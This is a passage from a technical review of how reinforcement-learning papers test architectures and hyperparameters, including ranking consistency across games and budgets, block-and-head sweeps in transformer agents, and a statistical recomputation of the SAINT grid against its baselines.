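| HalfCheetah | 4,358 | 3,515 | 3,693 |
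| Humanoid | 3,987 | 3,482 | 3,502 |
| Hopper | 1,875 | 2,074 | 2,434 |
| Walker2d | 1,265 | 2,371 | 2,426 |

The architecture experiment had twice as many configurations, which gives its maximum a small advantage, but on Walker2d it still fell far behind. Even the 95th percentile of the normalization experiment, 1,564, was above the best architecture score. One cause may be that the standard settings rescaled the value network's targets, which helped on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but hurt on Walker2d. The rescaling cannot be the only cause, because the training-setup experiment, which varied how the agent gathered and reused its data, reached high scores with it still on.

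A researcher who swept 4,000 architectures on Walker2d with those poor fixed settings might have ranked them differently with better ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues warn of this risk when choices interact.

### From one agent, data budget or game to another

If the best settings were the same everywhere, a researcher could tune once on a task that needs little compute and reuse the result. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the best settings carry over, using about 108,000 training runs on 26 Atari games. They used two agents that learn to estimate Q: DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN, and DER, the older Rainbow agent with its hyperparameters retuned for short training.

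Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 groups of hyperparameters separately rather than in a grid, with five seeds per setting. They trained at two data budgets. The smaller was 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames, because the agent acts once every four frames. The larger was 40 million frames. One run took two to four hours at the smaller budget and one to two days at the larger, so they tried more values at the smaller budget and tested only a subset of them at the larger.

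To summarize the results they introduced the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency score, or THC, which measures how much the ranking of a hyperparameter's values changes between settings. A setting here is an agent, a data budget or a game. Let H be the set of values tried for one hyperparameter, |H| their number, and r_s(h) the rank of value h in setting s. The score is

THC(H) = (1/|H|) × Σ over h in H of [max_s r_s(h) − min_s r_s(h)] / (|H| − 1).

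The numerator is the gap between a value's worst and best ranks. The formula divides this gap by |H| − 1, the largest possible gap, to put it between 0 and 1, then averages over all the values. A score of 0 means the ranking never changes, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning.

The ranks allow for noise. If the confidence intervals of two values overlap, the method averages the positions they could occupy. For example, suppose three values have intervals of 400–600, 250–350 and 200–300. The first gets rank 1 because its interval lies above the others. The other two overlap, so each gets rank 2.5, the average of 2 and 3.

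As a worked example, suppose a researcher tests networks with one, two and three layers on four games and gets these ranks:

| Layers | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Largest gap | Gap ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

The THC is (1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3 = 0.83. Without Game 4, the gaps would be 1, 1 and 0, and the score would be (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.33. A single unusual game can raise the score sharply because the formula uses each value's largest gap, which adding games can never lower.

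Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that good settings mostly carried over between the two agents. The THC scores for this comparison, which are higher when rankings are less consistent, were all below 0.5 and generally lower at the small data budget. Good settings mostly did not carry over from the small budget to the large one. Rankings were least consistent between games, where the scores were highest.

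The THC scores alone are weaker evidence for this pattern than they seem. Ranking three values at random in two settings gives an expected score of 0.44, and ranking five values gives 0.40, so a score just below 0.5 between two agents is no better than chance. With 26 random rankings, the expected score is almost exactly 1. Comparisons across 26 games therefore tend to give higher scores than comparisons between two agents or two budgets, which explains part of the difference between games and agents.

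The particular reversals are more convincing. With DrQ(ε) at the large budget, a batch size of 4 was best on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and worst on nearly all the other games. With DER on Gopher, cutting the update horizon (the number of steps of real reward in each learning target) from 10 to 1 multiplied the return by about 28. A researcher who tuned on Gopher alone would have learned little about the other games.

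Several reversals concern the architecture itself. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried one to four convolutional layers, which process the image, and one to four dense layers, which combine the results. They also varied the widths of both kinds of layer, compared layer and batch normalization with none, and tried 15 activation functions. Their appendix describes these effects:

- **Convolutional width between games.** For DER at the large budget, a quarter of the standard width was clearly best on five games, including Assault and Seaquest, and worst on Breakout, Krull and Q*bert.
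- **Convolutional width between budgets.** The same quarter-width setting was the worst at the small budget and the best at the large one.
- **Dense width between games.** For DrQ(ε) at the large budget, 768 units per layer worked best on Amidar, Assault, Hero and Q*bert, while 128 was best on most other games. DER also preferred 768 on some games, but on different ones.
- **Normalization between budgets.** Layer normalization in the dense layers did worse than no normalization at the small budget and was the best choice at the large one.

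The appendix highlights no such reversal for depth or activation functions, and the detailed curves are on the project's website. Depth may have been more consistent than width, but the lack of a highlighted reversal does not prove it.

These results show that a sweep on one task at one budget can mislead. A paper that tested widths only at 100,000 steps would have advised against the width that did best with a hundred times more data, and one that tested layer normalization at that budget would have reported that it hurts. The study is limited because its two agents learn in similar ways, neither uses a transformer, and their standard settings were chosen for the small budget. It also changed hyperparameters separately, so we don't know whether a narrow network would still do best at the large budget after the other settings were retuned for it.

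### Which method wins on which tasks

The ranking of whole methods also changes with the tasks. ACT ranked first across all 57 control datasets combined. To check how often a different method would rank first on fewer datasets, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes. They counted a subset only if the same other method ranked first on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

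| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

With 25 datasets the rate fell to about 10%. Many published test suites have around ten to fifteen datasets, and the original control experiments for Decision Transformer used twelve. Omi and colleagues also searched the random subsets and found a ten-dataset subset on which Decision Transformer was clearly first and a twelve-dataset subset on which BCQ was clearly first. An author who chose the tasks after seeing the results could therefore make a good case for any of the three methods.

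Small changes in the data can reverse a result. Two of the datasets use the same task, in which a simulated robot hand opens a door. One contains 25 demonstrations by people, and the other mixes demonstrations with the behaviour of a policy trained to imitate them. On the human data, ACT scored 0.52 and Decision Transformer scored 0.04. On the mixed data, ACT scored 0.06 and Decision Transformer scored 1.23. Both methods use transformers and both had been tuned. A paper that tested them on only one of these datasets would have reported a very large gain for one over the other.

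Omi and colleagues found similar disagreement when they grouped the control datasets by source: people, scripts, trained agents, imitating policies, or planners combined with trained agents. Rankings from different groups had an average τ of about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes, so the source of the data made rankings less consistent than small samples alone would. Testing an architecture with more hyperparameter settings on a single task cannot make up for this inconsistency.

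### Borrowed settings

A setting can lose first place on a new task and still work well. THC compares ranks, so it cannot distinguish between a setting that falls from first to third by a tiny margin and one that fails completely. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures the score lost by using one fixed configuration rather than tuning for each environment.

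Omi and colleagues tested how well borrowed settings perform in absolute terms. For each of six algorithms, they pooled the top 10% of trials on a set of training environments. They then set each numerical hyperparameter to its median in that pool and each categorical one to its most common value, and tested the resulting configuration on held-out environments. They repeated the procedure five times, with five new environments each time.

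The interquartile mean over the 25 held-out environments was 0.47 with the software library's standard settings, 0.70 with the borrowed settings and 0.93 with full tuning. Borrowing therefore achieved half the improvement of full tuning, with no trial runs on the new environment. Omi and colleagues explain this by showing that good values often occupy broad ranges that overlap between environments. For each hyperparameter on a new environment, they estimated the distribution of values among successful trials and marked a region containing 80% of it. The borrowed values fell inside this region between 61% and 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with between 33% and 63% for the library's standard values.

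The other half of the gain was harder to get. The most influential hyperparameters and their best values differed between environments, so no single configuration could match the best values in every environment. The procedure also picks each value separately, so it can miss values that work only in combination.

The remaining gap is large enough to look like an improvement. Suppose two architectures are equally good, but researchers tune the new one fully and give the old one borrowed settings. If the averages from this test applied, the new architecture would score 0.93 and the old one 0.70. With the library's standard settings, the old one would score 0.47, and the new one would appear almost twice as good.

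## How do papers test an architecture across block and head counts?

A sweep over blocks and heads guards against gains that come from unequal tuning only if it also covers the baseline, and few do. The GTrXL paper, which adds gates to a transformer, is an exception because it draws settings at random for both the new network and the baseline. Most other papers vary only the new network, in quite different ways.

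### Layers, then heads

*Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022) varies the number of layers (blocks) and the number of heads separately in TrMRL, an agent that trains on a family of related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent's network is a transformer that reads its recent observations, actions and rewards. Melo tested up to 12 layers, and ran both sweeps on two tasks. In HalfCheetahVel, a simulated runner has to match an unknown target speed, and in Reach-v2, a robot arm has to find an unknown point.

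Four or eight layers did better than one on HalfCheetahVel, but with twelve the agent began to learn more slowly. Adding layers also helped on Reach-v2. Adding heads helped slightly on HalfCheetahVel and made no significant difference on Reach-v2.

These results suggest that depth matters more than heads near Melo's chosen configuration, and that the best depth depends on the task. The small benefit from heads could be noise. Each curve averages three seeds and has a bootstrap interval, and Agarwal and colleagues found such intervals too narrow with three runs per task. Because the sweep included only TrMRL, it can't show whether TrMRL would keep its lead over older methods at other depths, or whether those methods would improve with larger networks.

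In a depth sweep, researchers must also choose whether to hold fixed the starting weights or the rule that sets them. TrMRL keeps the same rule at every depth, multiplying some of its starting weights by 0.67 × N^(−1/4), where N is the number of layers, so the factor falls from 0.67 for one layer to about 0.36 for twelve. Melo found this initialization crucial on HalfCheetahVel and unimportant on Reach-v2. If the factor had stayed at 0.67, the deeper networks might have failed for that reason alone.

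### Depth alone on an easy game

In *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) varied only depth. George trained an agent that used a transformer to remember earlier frames on the Atari game Pong for 10 million steps, with one, two and three layers. The one- and two-layer networks learned faster than the three-layer network, although the third layer increased the parameter count from 2.77 to 3.63 million.

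George suggests that Pong demands too little memory for a deeper transformer to be useful. Returns are also capped at 21, because a game ends when one player reaches 21 points, and five of the six architectures in the thesis finished between 19.8 and 20.4. Extra depth can therefore change how quickly the agent learns Pong but barely change its final score. George does not report how many seeds the depth test used, so the difference in learning speed may be partly luck.

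A second test in the thesis comes closer to separating depth from size. It used a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches and compares them by attention. Its vectors were only 16 numbers long, and most of its parameters were in a single layer outside the blocks, so going from one attention layer to four raised the parameter count by only 2.5%, from 0.559 to 0.573 million. Training time more than doubled, from 7.6 to 16.2 hours, and performance improved slightly. George then used one layer in all later experiments with this architecture. This was a reasonable way to save time, but results on Pong give little evidence about the best depth for harder games.

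### A grid with one seed

*Goal-guided Transformer-enabled Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Autonomous Navigation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests nine combinations of block and head counts, all trained with one fixed seed in a simulated laboratory. The agent steers a small ground vehicle using a fisheye camera. The transformer receives the goal's location along with the image patches, so it can attend to the parts of the scene that matter for the route.

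All nine networks learned at a similar pace, and scores rose slightly with more blocks and heads. The best and worst networks both had sixteen heads, but the best had eight blocks and the worst had two. If that pattern is real, the best number of heads depends on the number of blocks.

One seed per network is too few to establish that block or head count affects the score. If all nine networks were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would still exceed the worst by about three standard deviations on average. In a three-by-three grid, the best and worst networks would also have the same number of heads a quarter of the time, because two of the eight other networks share the best one's head count. Giving every network the same seed doesn't remove this noise, since networks of different shapes start from different weights and soon collect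 different data.

More generally, a full description of a three-by-three grid needs nine numbers: one for the overall mean, two for the effect of blocks, two for the effect of heads and four for their interaction. One run per network gives only nine results, so there is no data left to estimate the noise.

The paper's main comparison is sounder than the grid. Huang and colleagues chose two blocks and four heads to suit the vehicle's limited computer, rather than picking the highest score from the sweep. They trained each method with five seeds. They report that a competing vision transformer with the same two blocks and four heads has 0.45 million parameters, while their own network has 0.46 million, so network size is unlikely to explain the gain. But they did not run the competitor through the grid, and a deeper version might have narrowed the gap.

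### A different shape for each dataset

Some researchers adjust the shape of the network for each task and report only the final choice. One 2024 transformer for offline learning started with four layers and eight heads. Its developers removed layers if the training curve rose and then fell, which they took as overfitting, and tried adding layers if it kept rising. Over 19 datasets, they ended up with three layers on three, four on nine, five on six and six on one. They kept eight heads on all but one dataset, where they used four.

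Unlike a sweep, this per-environment tuning shows only what the method can achieve after adjustment. Without scores for the rejected shapes, a reader can't tell how much the fifth layer mattered on a given dataset. The developers also took many of the scores for older methods from earlier papers, and those methods may not have had the same amount of tuning. Omi and colleagues found that tuning could reverse the ranking of two offline methods, so a small lead in such a comparison is weak evidence for the architecture.

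### One transformer against one plain network

In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) studied offline policies that take a requested advantage as an input. Requesting a higher advantage should make the policy choose better actions, but the request has little effect on a policy trained in the simplest way. They tested a single transformer to see whether a more expressive network would fix this known fault.

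Zhou and Levine compared a plain network with a transformer on 20 simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark, using four seeds. The plain network had about 1.39 million parameters and used the requested advantage to rescale the signals at every layer. The transformer had about 3.23 million parameters, with four blocks, eight heads and a width of 256. They lowered its learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001 to prevent overfitting. The transformer's actions varied more with the requested advantage, but the request barely affected its training gradient. Overall, the transformer scored slightly lower than the plain network.

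Adjusting the learning rate made the test fairer, and the tasks left plenty of room for improvement. The plain network succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts in two of the four task groups, and the paper's new training method reached 79% in one of those two. This is good evidence that switching to an ordinary transformer does not fix the problem.

A transformer's failure in one configuration is weaker evidence about transformers in general than about that configuration. One success is enough to show that an architecture can work, but after one failure, a different depth or critic might still have done better. On one task group, Zhou and Levine tested two critic sizes with four methods, and two layers of 128 units clearly beat four layers of 512 for nearly all of them.

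### Recent sweeps of larger networks

These papers use few layers compared with some recent work. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) varied depth from 4 to 64 layers on ten tasks in which an agent must reach a commanded goal. Their networks are stacks of ordinary layers without attention heads, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output to make deep networks easier to train. The deeper networks performed 2 to 5 times as well as the four-layer ones on robot manipulation, and more than 50 times as well on tasks with a simulated humanoid.

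Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers in one maze and at 64 in another. A sweep that stopped at five layers would have missed both jumps, and readers could easily have taken its flat scores as evidence that depth does not matter.

Wang and colleagues also compared depth with width on three tasks. Widening a four-layer network from 256 to 2,048 units per layer helped, but a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than the widest one on all three tasks. The number of weights between hidden layers grows with depth times the square of the width, so the deeper network had only about one thirty-second as many. Its advantage can't have come from having more parameters, an explanation that a block-by-head grid at fixed width could not have ruled out.

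Other researchers have found width more useful than depth. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) varies only width, from 256 to 4,096 units, because of such earlier results with the same kind of agent, which is based on SAC and learns from bootstrapped value targets. Wang and colleagues instead trained a critic to identify which future state belongs with a given state and action, much like a classification problem. They suggest this training may be one reason their method benefits from depth. If so, the result of an architecture sweep may not carry over to a different learning algorithm.

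For transformers that learn online, choices outside the block and head counts can decide whether the agent learns at all. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, kept one block design throughout and varied how the agent used it, with three runs per agent. Two of their findings concern choices that a block-by-head grid normally leaves fixed:

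- **Sharing between actor and critic.** Training collapsed when both updated the same transformer. It was stable when each had its own, or when only the actor could update the shared one.
- **What the transformer reads.** When the task hid the robot's velocity, agents did best if each input vector combined an observation, an action and a reward. When the agent could observe the full state, observations alone were enough.

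If the actor and critic share a transformer in the unstable way, a researcher could test a dozen combinations of blocks and heads, see them all fail, and wrongly blame the transformer.

### Comparing the designs

None of the transformer papers in the table put a competing architecture through the same sweep.

| Design | Example | Tasks and seeds | Treatment of the baseline | What the design can support |
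|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number at a time | Melo | 2 tasks, 3 seeds | Left out of the sweep | The effect of layers or heads near one configuration |
| Depth alone | George | 1 easy game | None in the depth test | Learning speed at each depth on Pong |
| Grid | Huang and colleagues | 1 task, 1 seed | One shape | All nine networks can learn the task |
| Shape chosen per dataset | A 2024 offline transformer | 19 datasets, 5 seeds | Many scores from earlier papers | The score after tuning |
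| One alternative network | Zhou and Levine | 20 tasks, 4 seeds | One shape | Whether this transformer beats this plain network |
| Wide range of depths | Wang and colleagues | 10 tasks | The four-layer version of the same method | The effect of depth under this learning algorithm |

The full grid in *SAINT* belongs with the navigation study in this table.

### Why one change at a time misses interactions

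Two hyperparameters interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Let R(b, h) be the true mean return of a network with b blocks and h heads. For two or eight blocks and four or sixteen heads, the interaction is

[R(8, 16) − R(8, 4)] − [R(2, 16) − R(2, 4)].

The interaction between block count and head count is the effect of the extra heads in the deep network minus their effect in the shallow one. A researcher who starts from two blocks and four heads and changes one number at a time measures R(2, 4), R(8, 4) and R(2, 16), but not R(8, 16), and so can't calculate the interaction.

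Suppose the three measured returns are 100, 105 and 90. Extra blocks appear to add 5 and extra heads to subtract 10, so if the effects simply add up, the untested network with both changes would score 95. The same three measurements are equally consistent with a score of 70 or 120. Running more seeds of the three tested networks does not help, because nobody trained the one with both changes.

A grid includes that network, but measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many seeds per configuration. If runs have a standard deviation of σ and each configuration has N seeds, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of σ√(2/N). The interaction combines four means, so its standard error is σ√(4/N). With σ = 10 and five seeds per configuration, the interaction's standard error is about 8.9. An interaction of 25, as in the case where the untested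 network scores 120, would probably be distinguishable from noise, while one of 10 would not.

Wang and colleagues found an interaction of this kind between depth and batch size, the number of examples in each update. On a humanoid task, larger batches made little difference to the original four-layer network but improved the deeper ones. Someone who varied batch size only in the original network would have thought it safe to keep batch size fixed.

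The actor and critic can also interact, though researchers often enlarge one and hold the other fixed to isolate its effect. *RN-D* (2026) does this with PPO on two tasks, widening the actor from 64 to 512 units. Wider actors generally learned faster, but the widest sometimes ended training level with narrower ones or slightly below them. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses a much larger actor, with ten blocks and 106 million parameters, and reports no large gain when the critic stays the same size. Neither result rules out a benefit from enlarging both networks together. When Wang and colleagues varied the depth of both, the critic's depth mattered more on a robot-arm task and the actor's mattered more in a maze, while the humanoid task required both to be deeper.

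## What does one published twelve-configuration grid show when it is recomputed?

In a paper released in May 2025 and revised in February 2026, Landers and colleagues published a mean and a standard deviation for every configuration in their SAINT grid and for three baselines on the same task, so readers can check the grid with a calculator. They conclude that SAINT is robust because all twelve configurations scored higher than every baseline. The published means are all higher, but many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds.

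### How SAINT makes several choices at once

In SAINT (Sub-Action Interaction Network using Transformers), each of the agent's simultaneous choices is a sub-action, and together they form a joint action. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of sub-actions. A simulated dog with 38 sub-actions and three options for each has 3³⁸, or about 1.35 × 10¹⁸, joint actions.

Landers and colleagues compare SAINT with several simpler policies:

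- A flat policy has one probability for every joint action, which becomes impossible in large action spaces.
- A factored policy has a separate set of probabilities for each sub-action, given the state. The dog needs only 38 × 3 = 114 of them.
- An autoregressive policy picks the sub-actions one after another, and each pick depends on the earlier ones. It can represent any dependence between sub-actions, but someone has to choose an order, even where no natural order exists.

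SAINT starts with one learned vector for each sub-action and no information about order. It then uses a method called FiLM to incorporate the state. A small network takes the state as input and computes how much to scale and shift the components of the vectors. Attention blocks then pass information between the vectors. Finally, a separate output layer for each sub-action turns its vector into probabilities, and the agent draws all the sub-actions at the same time. In the 2026 dissertation *Reinforcement Learning in Combinatorial Action Spaces*, Landers calls this last step parallel decoding and notes that the computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of sub-actions.

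Parallel decoding also limits what the policy can express. Landers, Killian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, describe a follow-up system with the same kind of policy and write its joint probability as a product:

π(a | s) = π(a₁ | s, z₁) × π(a₂ | s, z₂) × … × π(a_N | s, z_N).

Here zᵢ is the vector for sub-action i after the attention blocks. It depends on the state, but not on what the agent samples for the other sub-actions. Suppose two traffic signals should favour the same direction, and north–south and east–west are equally good. An autoregressive policy can choose each direction half of the time and never mismatch the signals. If SAINT gives each direction a probability of one half at each signal, the signals mismatch half of the time. It can avoid mismatches only by making one of the matching pairs almost certain.

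A factored policy that sees the whole state could learn to do that too, given a large enough network. Both kinds of policy make their draws independently once the state is fixed, so SAINT's advantage over the factored policy must come from learning good combinations more easily.

### The task and the printed results

Landers and colleagues ran the grid on CityFlow-Irregular, a simulation of four closely spaced intersections with roads of different capacities. The agent observes how many vehicles are waiting in each lane. An intersection's pressure is the absolute difference between its incoming and outgoing vehicle counts, and the reward at each step is the negative of the average pressure. Returns are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better.

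The task has 375 valid joint actions, fewer than any other task in the paper. SAINT's attention blocks compare only four vectors, one for each intersection, so this is a mild test of a method designed for very large action spaces.

The table gives the mean return and standard deviation for each configuration. Landers and colleagues state that all their results average five seeds.

| Blocks | 1 head | 2 heads | 4 heads | 8 heads |
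|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13,376.6 ± 973.3 | −13,416.6 ± 1,003.6 | −13,058.6 ± 725.5 | −13,744.5 ± 900.6 |
| 3 | −12,834.6 ± 499.8 | −13,195.0 ± 618.8 | −13,209.5 ± 778.8 | −13,156.5 ± 581.9 |
| 5 | −13,320.7 ± 831.7 | −13,658.8 ± 855.6 | −13,664.3 ± 961.5 | −13,664.8 ± 822.3 |

The baselines, all trained with PPO, scored as follows:

| Baseline | Return |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −13,995.9 ± 789.4 |
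| Factored | −14,200.5 ± 1,127.4 |
| Flat (standard PPO) | −14,442.5 ± 1,180.0 |

The best SAINT configuration (three blocks, one head) beat the weakest (one block, eight heads) by about 7%. Among the three-block configurations, those with two and four heads had the two lowest means and the two largest standard deviations, and the one with eight heads did slightly better than either. This does not fit Landers and colleagues' description, in which three blocks with two to four heads give strong and stable results and eight heads tend to do worse.

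### Can the grid rank block and head counts?

The statistics from here through the discussion of the shared baseline are new calculations from the means and standard deviations that Landers and colleagues published. The calculations assume five independent seeds per configuration and returns that roughly follow a bell curve.

The twelve SAINT means average −13,358. Averaging the twelve squared standard deviations and taking the square root gives an estimated seed noise of 811. The mean of five runs then has a standard error of 811/√5, or about 363. If all twelve configurations were equally good, their printed means would still vary with a standard deviation of about 363. The actual standard deviation of the twelve means is smaller, at 284.

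An F test compares the two figures as a ratio of variances:

F = 284² / 363² ≈ 0.61.

Seed noise alone would produce a ratio near 1, and real differences between configurations push it higher. With 11 degrees of freedom for the twelve means and 48 for the noise, equally good configurations would give a ratio of 0.61 or more about four times in five.

Averaging over rows or columns bases each figure on more runs, but the result is much the same. Three blocks averaged −13,099, one block −13,399 and five blocks −13,577. If depth had no effect, the averages would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time. One, two, four and eight heads averaged −13,177, −13,423, −13,311 and −13,522, and differences at least that large would arise by chance about 70% of the time. The grid is very weak evidence that three blocks work best, and it gives no usable information about the number of heads.

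The configurations may still differ, even though no difference was detected. With five seeds each, two configurations would have to differ by about 1,000 points for a standard test to detect it, which is more than SAINT's average lead over any baseline except the flat policy. The whole grid allows a tighter estimate. If we treat the twelve configurations as a random sample of possible ones, the true standard deviation between configurations is probably below about 270 points, or 2% of the average return. This is some evidence, though limited, that block and head counts have no dramatic effect on this task.

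Two details of the experiment could change these figures. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs instead of by one less than that number. If Landers and colleagues used it, the corrected standard deviations are about 12% larger and F falls to 0.49. They may also have used the same five seeds for every configuration. If some seeds produced harder traffic for every network, this would inflate all the printed standard deviations without affecting the comparisons between configurations. A reader could correct for this by comparing configurations seed by seed, but that requires the return of every run, not just the means and standard deviations.

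### The best of twelve

The configuration with three blocks and one head scored 524 points above the SAINT average. A reader might take this as a reason to choose that configuration, and Landers and colleagues suggest that careful tuning can add another 5–10%.

Yet some configuration always comes first. The highest of twelve independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Here the relevant standard deviation is the standard error of one configuration's mean, so twelve equally good configurations would produce a winner with a lead of about

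1.63 × 363 ≈ 590.

The observed lead of 524 is slightly smaller. The 910-point gap between best and worst is also unremarkable, since chance alone would produce a gap of about 1,180 points on average.

The same selection affects comparisons with the baselines. The best configuration leads autoregressive PPO by 1,161 points, with a standard error of about 418. If this had been the only planned comparison, its p-value of about 0.03 would count as significant. But choosing the best of twelve after seeing the results inflates its lead by about 590 points on average, even if all twelve are equally good. Dunnett's test, a standard method for comparing many treatments with one control, accounts for this selection. In that test, the lead is about 2.3 standard errors, but significance at the 5% level with twelve comparisons requires at least 2.5, even if the test is one-sided.

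### The lead over autoregressive PPO

The statement that every configuration beats every baseline depends on the closest pair of means, those of the weakest SAINT configuration and the strongest baseline. SAINT with one block and eight heads scored −13,744.5 and autoregressive PPO scored −13,995.9, a lead of 251. The standard error of the difference is

√(900.6²/5 + 789.4²/5) ≈ 536.

The lead is less than half of its own standard error, so a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse it.

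That comparison is somewhat unfair to SAINT, because the worst of twelve configurations was probably unlucky. Pooling all 60 SAINT runs removes the problem. Their average leads autoregressive PPO by 638 points, and the standard error is

√(811²/60 + 789.4²/5) ≈ 368.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −330 to 1,600, and the p-value is about 0.15. If both methods have the same spread across seeds, which the printed figures make plausible, the p-value falls to about 0.10. SAINT is more likely than not better on this task, but considerable doubt remains because autoregressive PPO has only five runs.

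The evidence is better for the weaker claim that SAINT beats the typical baseline here, which is probably true. The three baselines together average −14,213, which is 855 points below the SAINT average, with a standard error of about 290 and a p-value of about 0.01. This does not settle whether SAINT beats the best baseline, which is the comparison that matters to somebody choosing a method.

### Why twelve wins are not twelve independent wins

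Most of the uncertainty in the pooled comparison comes from the baseline. Let H be the number of SAINT configurations, N the number of seeds for each, σ_s the standard deviation of SAINT's returns across seeds, and σ_b that of the baseline, which also has N seeds. If the configurations are equally good, the variance of SAINT's average lead is

σ_s²/(HN) + σ_b²/N.

Because H appears only in the first term, adding configurations shrinks SAINT's contribution to the standard error towards zero but leaves the baseline's unchanged. The baseline, autoregressive PPO, contributes 789.4/√5, or about 353, with five seeds, and the total cannot fall below that. The standard error is 368 with twelve configurations and would be 361 with 24.

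Adding baseline runs would help far more. With 60 seeds for autoregressive PPO as well, the standard error would be about 146. The comparison used 60 runs for SAINT and five for autoregressive PPO, and dividing those 65 runs differently would have given a better estimate without extra computing time. With three seeds for each SAINT configuration and 29 for the baseline, the standard error would have been about 199. That design still covers all twelve shapes, but it measures each less precisely.

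The shared baseline also ties the twelve comparisons together. Write Dᵢ = Sᵢ − B for the lead of configuration i, where Sᵢ is its mean and B is the baseline's mean. Two leads, Dᵢ and Dⱼ, contain the same B, so their covariance is the variance of B, and their correlation is

σ_b² / (σ_s² + σ_b²).

This is 0.5 if the two spreads are equal, and 0.49 with the printed values. If the baseline's five runs happened to go badly, all twelve SAINT configurations look better.

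Medical researchers often face this problem because they test several treatments against one control group. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* explains that sharing the control group reduces the number of patients a trial needs. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives an example in which two treatments each have 234 patients and 234 controls, with 134 of the controls used in both comparisons. The correlation between the two results is 134/(2 × 234), or 0.286. If the two comparisons shared all their controls, as comparisons in the SAINT grid do, the correlation would be 0.5.

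In that medical example, sharing controls makes false positives more likely to occur together, which slightly lowers the chance of at least one, from 4.94% in separate trials to 4.77%. This clustering does no harm to someone who counts any false positive as a failure, but it misleads someone who counts wins, as readers of the grid are encouraged to do.

Suppose autoregressive PPO and all twelve SAINT configurations are equally good. If the twelve comparisons were independent, SAINT would win them all with probability (1/2)¹², or one in 4,096. But they share one baseline, so SAINT wins them all whenever the baseline has the lowest of the thirteen means. Each mean is equally likely to be lowest, so the probability is one in 13, or about 8%.

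The result is more impressive against all three baselines together. If all fifteen methods were equally good, the three baselines would take the bottom three places only once in 455 times. The comparison of averages also favoured SAINT over the baselines as a group. But if the flat and factored policies really are worse and the autoregressive one is not, the probability that all twelve configurations beat all three baselines goes back up to about one in 13.

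### Much larger margins in the navigation tasks

The paper's case for SAINT is considerably stronger in the Combinatorial Navigation Environment (CoNE), where an agent moves through a space with many dimensions towards a goal. At each step it can switch on any combination of movements, two for each dimension, so a space with D dimensions has 2^(2D) joint actions. Some combinations cancel out and others drop the agent into a pit, which ends the episode with a large penalty. Which combinations are dangerous depends on the agent's position.

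Landers and colleagues trained SAINT and its closest baselines with the same A2C code. The last column of the table is a new calculation that divides SAINT's lead over the autoregressive policy by the standard error of that lead, assuming five seeds.

| Joint actions | SAINT | Autoregressive | Factored | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | −8.3 ± 0.0 | −8.3 ± 0.0 | −11.9 ± 1.0 | No lead |
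| 65 thousand | −9.9 ± 0.6 | −22.3 ± 8.1 | −45.8 ± 16.7 | 3.4 |
| 260 thousand | −12.5 ± 1.6 | −20.4 ± 2.6 | −51.6 ± 23.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 million | −12.2 ± 1.3 | −28.6 ± 3.1 | −50.9 ± 20.7 | 10.9 |
| 4 million | −14.4 ± 0.8 | −28.0 ± 2.7 | −36.6 ± 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 17 million | −13.4 ± 2.6 | −33.9 ± 10.8 | −44.1 ± 16.2 | 4.1 |

In the smallest space, the autoregressive policy tied with SAINT. In the larger spaces, SAINT's lead is far too large to be explained by a few unlucky seeds. Flat A2C and Wol-DDPG, which represents each joint action as a point in a continuous space, did much worse than any of these, with returns in the negative hundreds.

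Landers and colleagues also varied the share of interior positions that hold pits, in the space with 17 million joint actions. SAINT stayed ahead at every density. Its lead over the autoregressive policy shrank from 20.4 when 10% of the interior held pits to 8.9 when all of it did, because SAINT's return fell from −13.5 to −19.7 while the autoregressive policy's rose from −33.9 to −28.6. Landers and colleagues describe SAINT as more robust than its competitors to stronger dependence between sub-actions. The comparison with the factored policy supports that description better than the comparison with the autoregressive policy does.

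One of the paper's pit-density labels is probably wrong. The paper gives the density in the size experiment as 25%, but the baselines' returns for 17 million actions are identical to those at 10% density in the other experiment. SAINT wins comfortably under either label. At the density labelled 25% in the other experiment, it scored −15.5, compared with −33.3 for the factored policy and −42.2 for the autoregressive policy.

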